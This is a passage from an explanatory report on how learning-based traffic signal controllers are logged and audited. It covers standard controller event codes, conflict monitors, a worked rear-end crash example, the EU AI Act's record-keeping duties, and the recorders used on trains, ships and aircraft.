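Much of this research is still done in simulation. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) identifies two obstacles to using learning controllers on real streets. The controllers have to cope with traffic unlike any in their training, and they should not need training from scratch for every new network. *Sim2Signal* (2026) provides a benchmark for moving controllers from simulation to real streets. A record of the controller's inputs would be most valuable to an auditor when traffic is unusual, such as when a crowd leaves a football match.

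### What the controller logs

Many modern traffic signal controllers keep high-resolution data, which the US Federal Highway Administration's *A Methodology and Case Study* describes as a digital record of events inside the controller, such as a change from green to yellow. Sturdevant, Overman and colleagues (2012), from Indiana's transport department, Purdue University and three manufacturers, defined a common set of event codes, with times to the nearest tenth of a second.

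Each log entry contains a time, a code and the number of the phase or detector. For example, code 1 marks the start of a green, code 8 the start of a yellow and code 82 a detector switching on. The log also records why each green ended. Code 4 means no more cars were arriving, code 5 that the green reached its maximum length, and code 6 that a command forced it to end. A junction that logged five events a second at 16 bytes each would produce only 7 MB a day.

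Utah's transport department (UDOT) runs a system that turns these logs into reports for its engineers. UDOT's *ATSPM Component Details 4.3* lists a report on the gaps in oncoming traffic available to drivers turning left. The department uses the system mainly to find faulty detectors and poor timings, but an investigator can use the same log entries.

Companies now sell AI that adds to the standard log. Blue-Band says its Integrator-AI works with almost any controller, records extra types of event and, with lidar, can track every traveller through the junction. These tracks would show what cars did between detectors, which the standard log does not record. An auditor of a learning controller also needs evidence about the controller's decisions, which the tracks do not provide.

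### The conflict monitor

American signal cabinets contain a separate device called a conflict monitor, or a malfunction management unit in newer standards, because the software that chooses the phases cannot be the only protection against two crossing streams of traffic getting a green light at the same time. The device measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps, so it responds to the lights that are on, whatever the software requested.

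A technician sets the permitted signal combinations on a removable card, usually with wire links. Under the American standard NEMA TS 2, the monitor must act if a forbidden combination lasts more than 450 milliseconds and must ignore one that lasts less than 200. It then disconnects the controller from the lamps and makes them flash, normally until a technician resets the monitor. It also acts if a yellow light lasts less than about 2.7 seconds.

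The monitor keeps its own log of faults, including which lamps had power at the time. If a driver claims that both streets had a green, an investigator can compare that log with the controller's. The monitor does not check timing, so a learning controller could end every green at a dangerous moment without tripping it.

### A green cut short

Suppose a learning controller runs on its own computer and sends commands to an ordinary signal controller. The road has a 60 km/h limit and a detector 80 metres before the stop line, and the green must last between 15 and 40 seconds. A driver brakes hard when the light turns yellow, and the car behind hits theirs from behind. The second driver complains that the light changed too soon.

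| Seconds after 17:20:00 | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Phase | Green begins |
| 15.0 | Phase | Minimum green complete |
| 22.4 | Detector | Front car arrives |
| 23.4 | Detector | Rear car arrives |
| 23.8 | Command | Learning controller requests the end of the green |
| 23.9 | Phase | Forced end of green; yellow begins |
| 27.9 | Phase | Red begins |

An auditor cannot tell from the phase log alone what ended the green, because the signal controller uses code 6 both for outside commands and for its own timing plan. The auditor can find out from the command log if the two computers' clocks agree. If the learning controller's clock were half a second fast, its command would appear to come after the yellow had begun.

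The green lasted 23.9 seconds, so it met the minimum. To decide whether the learning controller cut it short, the investigator needs something to compare it with. Suppose the junction's old actuated rule kept the light green for 4 seconds after each car reached the detector. Under that rule, the rear car would have extended the green to at least 27.4 seconds, so the learning controller ended it at least 3.5 seconds earlier.

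At 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the front car was this far from the stop line when the yellow began:

80 − 16.7 × 1.5 ≈ 55 m

The driver could have crossed the line 3.3 seconds later, while the light was still yellow. Stopping was also possible, but it required uncomfortably hard braking, at about 3.6 m/s² after a one-second reaction. Some drivers at that distance go and others stop, and rear-end crashes happen when two drivers in a row choose differently. Engineers place detectors well before the line partly to avoid ending a green light when cars are at this distance.

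Under the old rule, the front car would have crossed at 27.2 seconds, while the light was still green. The rear car would have been 13 metres from the line when the yellow began, too close to stop, and would have followed it through. One detector doesn't measure speed, but the result is the same for both cars at any steady speed between 50 and 75 km/h. Ending the green early therefore contributed to the crash. The rear driver probably contributed too, by following only one second behind.

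The conflict monitor would have recorded nothing, because the yellow lasted 4 seconds and no conflicting lights came on. The controller's log has no entry for the crash either, so the investigator needs video or a witness to link the crash to this green light.

### Why the controller did it

The three logs show what the learning controller did, but several faults could explain it, and each would need a different repair. Its camera may have missed both cars. The network may have detected them but scored a switch more highly, because its training rewarded short delays and took no account of hard braking. A technician may have installed the wrong version of the model the day before.

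To separate them, the investigator needs the queue lengths and other inputs that the network received, the version of the model, and its score for each option. Some learning controllers choose at random but favor better options, so their logs must also include the random number behind each choice. Engineers could then replay the decision exactly. The standard event codes include none of this.

Storage is no obstacle. A system that makes one decision a second and records 5 kB for each produces 432 MB a day, or about 79 GB in six months. A driverless car that kept records of the same size would need ten times as much storage per hour of operation.

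The cause may also lie at another junction. *Systematic Analyses* describes a design in which every junction runs a copy of the same model and the copies do not communicate directly with each other. In early tests, they still seemed to help produce green waves, in which a group of cars meets one green light after another. If a wave breaks down, the auditor has no messages between junctions to read and has to compare the logs of neighbouring junctions. A fault in the model would also repeat at every junction that uses it.

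### The EU AI Act's logging duties

From 2 December 2027, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components in road traffic management, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the systems in use.

Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, such as the city that runs the signals, as appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains. Someone injured at a junction who waits eight months to see a lawyer could find that both the provider and the city have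 deleted the logs.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. It specifies no list of events, sampling rate or clock accuracy for traffic signals. A regulator could argue that a learning controller is not traceable without a record of its inputs and scores, but the article does not mention them.

#### Which signals count

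In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the regulation's introduction, AI intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency has no safety function. A company could therefore market a learning controller as a way to reduce delays and argue that it falls outside the act.

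The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, however, classes AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly as high-risk. It excludes software that only analyses traffic flow without triggering any changes. These examples come from draft guidelines that the Commission published in May, before the definition changed, so the final version may classify these systems differently.

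The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) recommend considering whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A provider could reasonably argue that the conflict monitor is such a backup for conflicting greens, but not for the rear-end crash above, which the monitor could not have prevented.

The draft also limits the category to systems used by organisations that a member state has designated as critical entities, so the same controller could be high-risk in one city and not in the next. ERTICO's *TM2.0 calls for sector specific engagement on AI Act guidelines* reports that TM2.0, a group of public and private traffic management organisations, wrote to the EU's AI Office to ask for consistent classification and a clearer distinction between advisory tools and autonomous systems. That distinction matters in practice because an auditor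 can question the engineer who receives a recommended timing plan, while a learning controller has no engineer in that role.

Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Public authorities run most traffic signals, so the 2030 deadline will apply to many existing controllers. Before then, cities and companies may disagree about whether retraining a neural network on new traffic data counts as a significant change.

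#### Why cars are different

The act puts cars, trains, marine equipment and aircraft in a separate list of products that already have their own safety laws. Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not apply directly to these products. Each sector's own rules are to incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, which include the duty to produce logs but not the duties in Articles 19 and 26 to keep them for six months.

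The provisions that connect the AI Act to these sectors have applied since 27 July 2026, but they set no date by which the rules for cars must include logging. Until the Commission adds that requirement, carmakers' duties come from the recorder rules for vehicles. If a driverless car crashed with a car that had just been given a green light by a learning traffic signal, the AI Act could therefore guarantee six months of logs from the signal but none from the driverless car.

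### Recorders on trains, ships and aircraft

The older recorders differ from a car's mainly in how long they store data and how much damage they can survive. The table gives typical requirements for new equipment.

| Recorder | Storage time | Protection | Requirement specific to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotive event recorder (US) | 48 hours | An hour at 750 °C; crushing; immersion | None |
| Ship's voyage data recorder | 48 hours in protected capsules, 30 days in a separate memory | An hour at 1,100 °C; depth of 6,000 metres; one capsule floats free | Voluntary code for autonomous ships |
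| Flight recorders | 25 hours of flight data; 2 hours of cockpit sound, or 25 on newer large aircraft | Impact of 3,400 g; an hour at 1,100 °C; depth of 6,000 metres | EU rules in preparation |

#### Trains

European trains that use ETCS, the continent's standard train control system, carry a juridical recorder, whose data may serve as evidence. It records the train's speed and position, the driver's actions, the onboard computer's commands to the brakes, and the messages from the track, including the movement authority, which sets how far the train may go.

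A train's recorded movement authority shows an auditor what the train had permission to do, which a car's recorder does not show. The onboard computer uses the movement authority to calculate how fast the train may travel at each point, and it applies the brakes if the train exceeds that speed. The auditor can repeat the calculation. For a car, the nearest equivalent to the movement authority is traffic law, which an investigator has to interpret.

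American rules also require a train's recorder to capture enough data to tell whether the driver or an onboard computer was involved when the train brakes. If cars had to record this too, and not only when the ADS switched on or off, it would be easier to establish who was in control each time the brakes were applied.

Trains also take longer to stop, so small timestamp errors matter less in an audit. A train travelling at 160 km/h that brakes at 0.7 m/s² takes 63 seconds and 1.4 kilometres to stop. A one-second timestamp error at that speed corresponds to 44 metres, or about 3% of the stopping distance. In the late stop, only 2.4 seconds passed between first detection and impact.

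#### Ships

A voyage data recorder stores the ship's position, speed and heading, bridge audio, the radar display, the orders sent to the rudder and engine, and how the rudder and engine responded. Comparing the orders with the responses shows whether the crew gave the wrong order or the machinery failed to carry it out.

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships, published in its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026). Under the code, a ship's systems should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to restore a complete record of operations, including remote control and automated decision-making. Data stored on board should be protected during an incident, and investigators should receive the logs on request.

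That wording is broader than the car rules. A complete record of a decision-making process could include the courses the software evaluated and rejected, although the code does not list them. The code also calls for software to be explainable and auditable, and for every autonomous ship to have a human master responsible for it. It applies the voyage recorder rules to all autonomous ships, whereas the ordinary rules exempt cargo ships of less than 3,000 gross tonnage.

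The IMO's safety code for autonomous ships took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary. The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). Until 2032, the country where a ship is registered, its flag state, will decide how much of the code to enforce.

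Collisions at sea usually develop slowly. Two ships may have ten minutes to avoid each other, and a voyage recorder that saves the radar display every 15 seconds would capture 40 images in that time. Unlike most cars, large ships also broadcast their position, course and speed by radio every few seconds. Coastal stations and other ships can record these broadcasts, so an investigator can check the ship's own log against them.

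#### Aircraft

A flight data recorder on a modern airliner stores dozens of signals, often many more, including whether the autopilot was on and in which mode. Cockpit microphones record what the pilots say about it. Many airlines also copy flight data to a second, more easily removed recorder and analyse it after ordinary flights, so they can find a pattern of unstable landings before one ends in an accident. Car recorders that save data only when there is a collision cannot provide this kind of evidence.

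The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for AI. Its *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* commit it to responding to the part of the AI Act that includes Article 12, on record-keeping. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, offers technical guidance on making AI trustworthy, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Under EASA's earlier guidance on machine learning, applicants should provide a way to record the data needed to explain after a flight how an AI system behaved, including its exchanges with the crew.

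The proposal would initially limit how critical AI's tasks could be, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It would also prevent safety-related AI from learning in service. This would help auditors, because if a network changed during each flight, they would need a saved copy of it from every moment they investigated.

Under such limits, many of the first systems are likely to advise pilots rather than fly the aircraft. If a system recommended a runway and the crew accepted it, investigators would need to know what the screen showed, how long the crew had to consider it and what they replied. A similar exchange, between a car and its remote assistant, was central to the Austin school bus incident.
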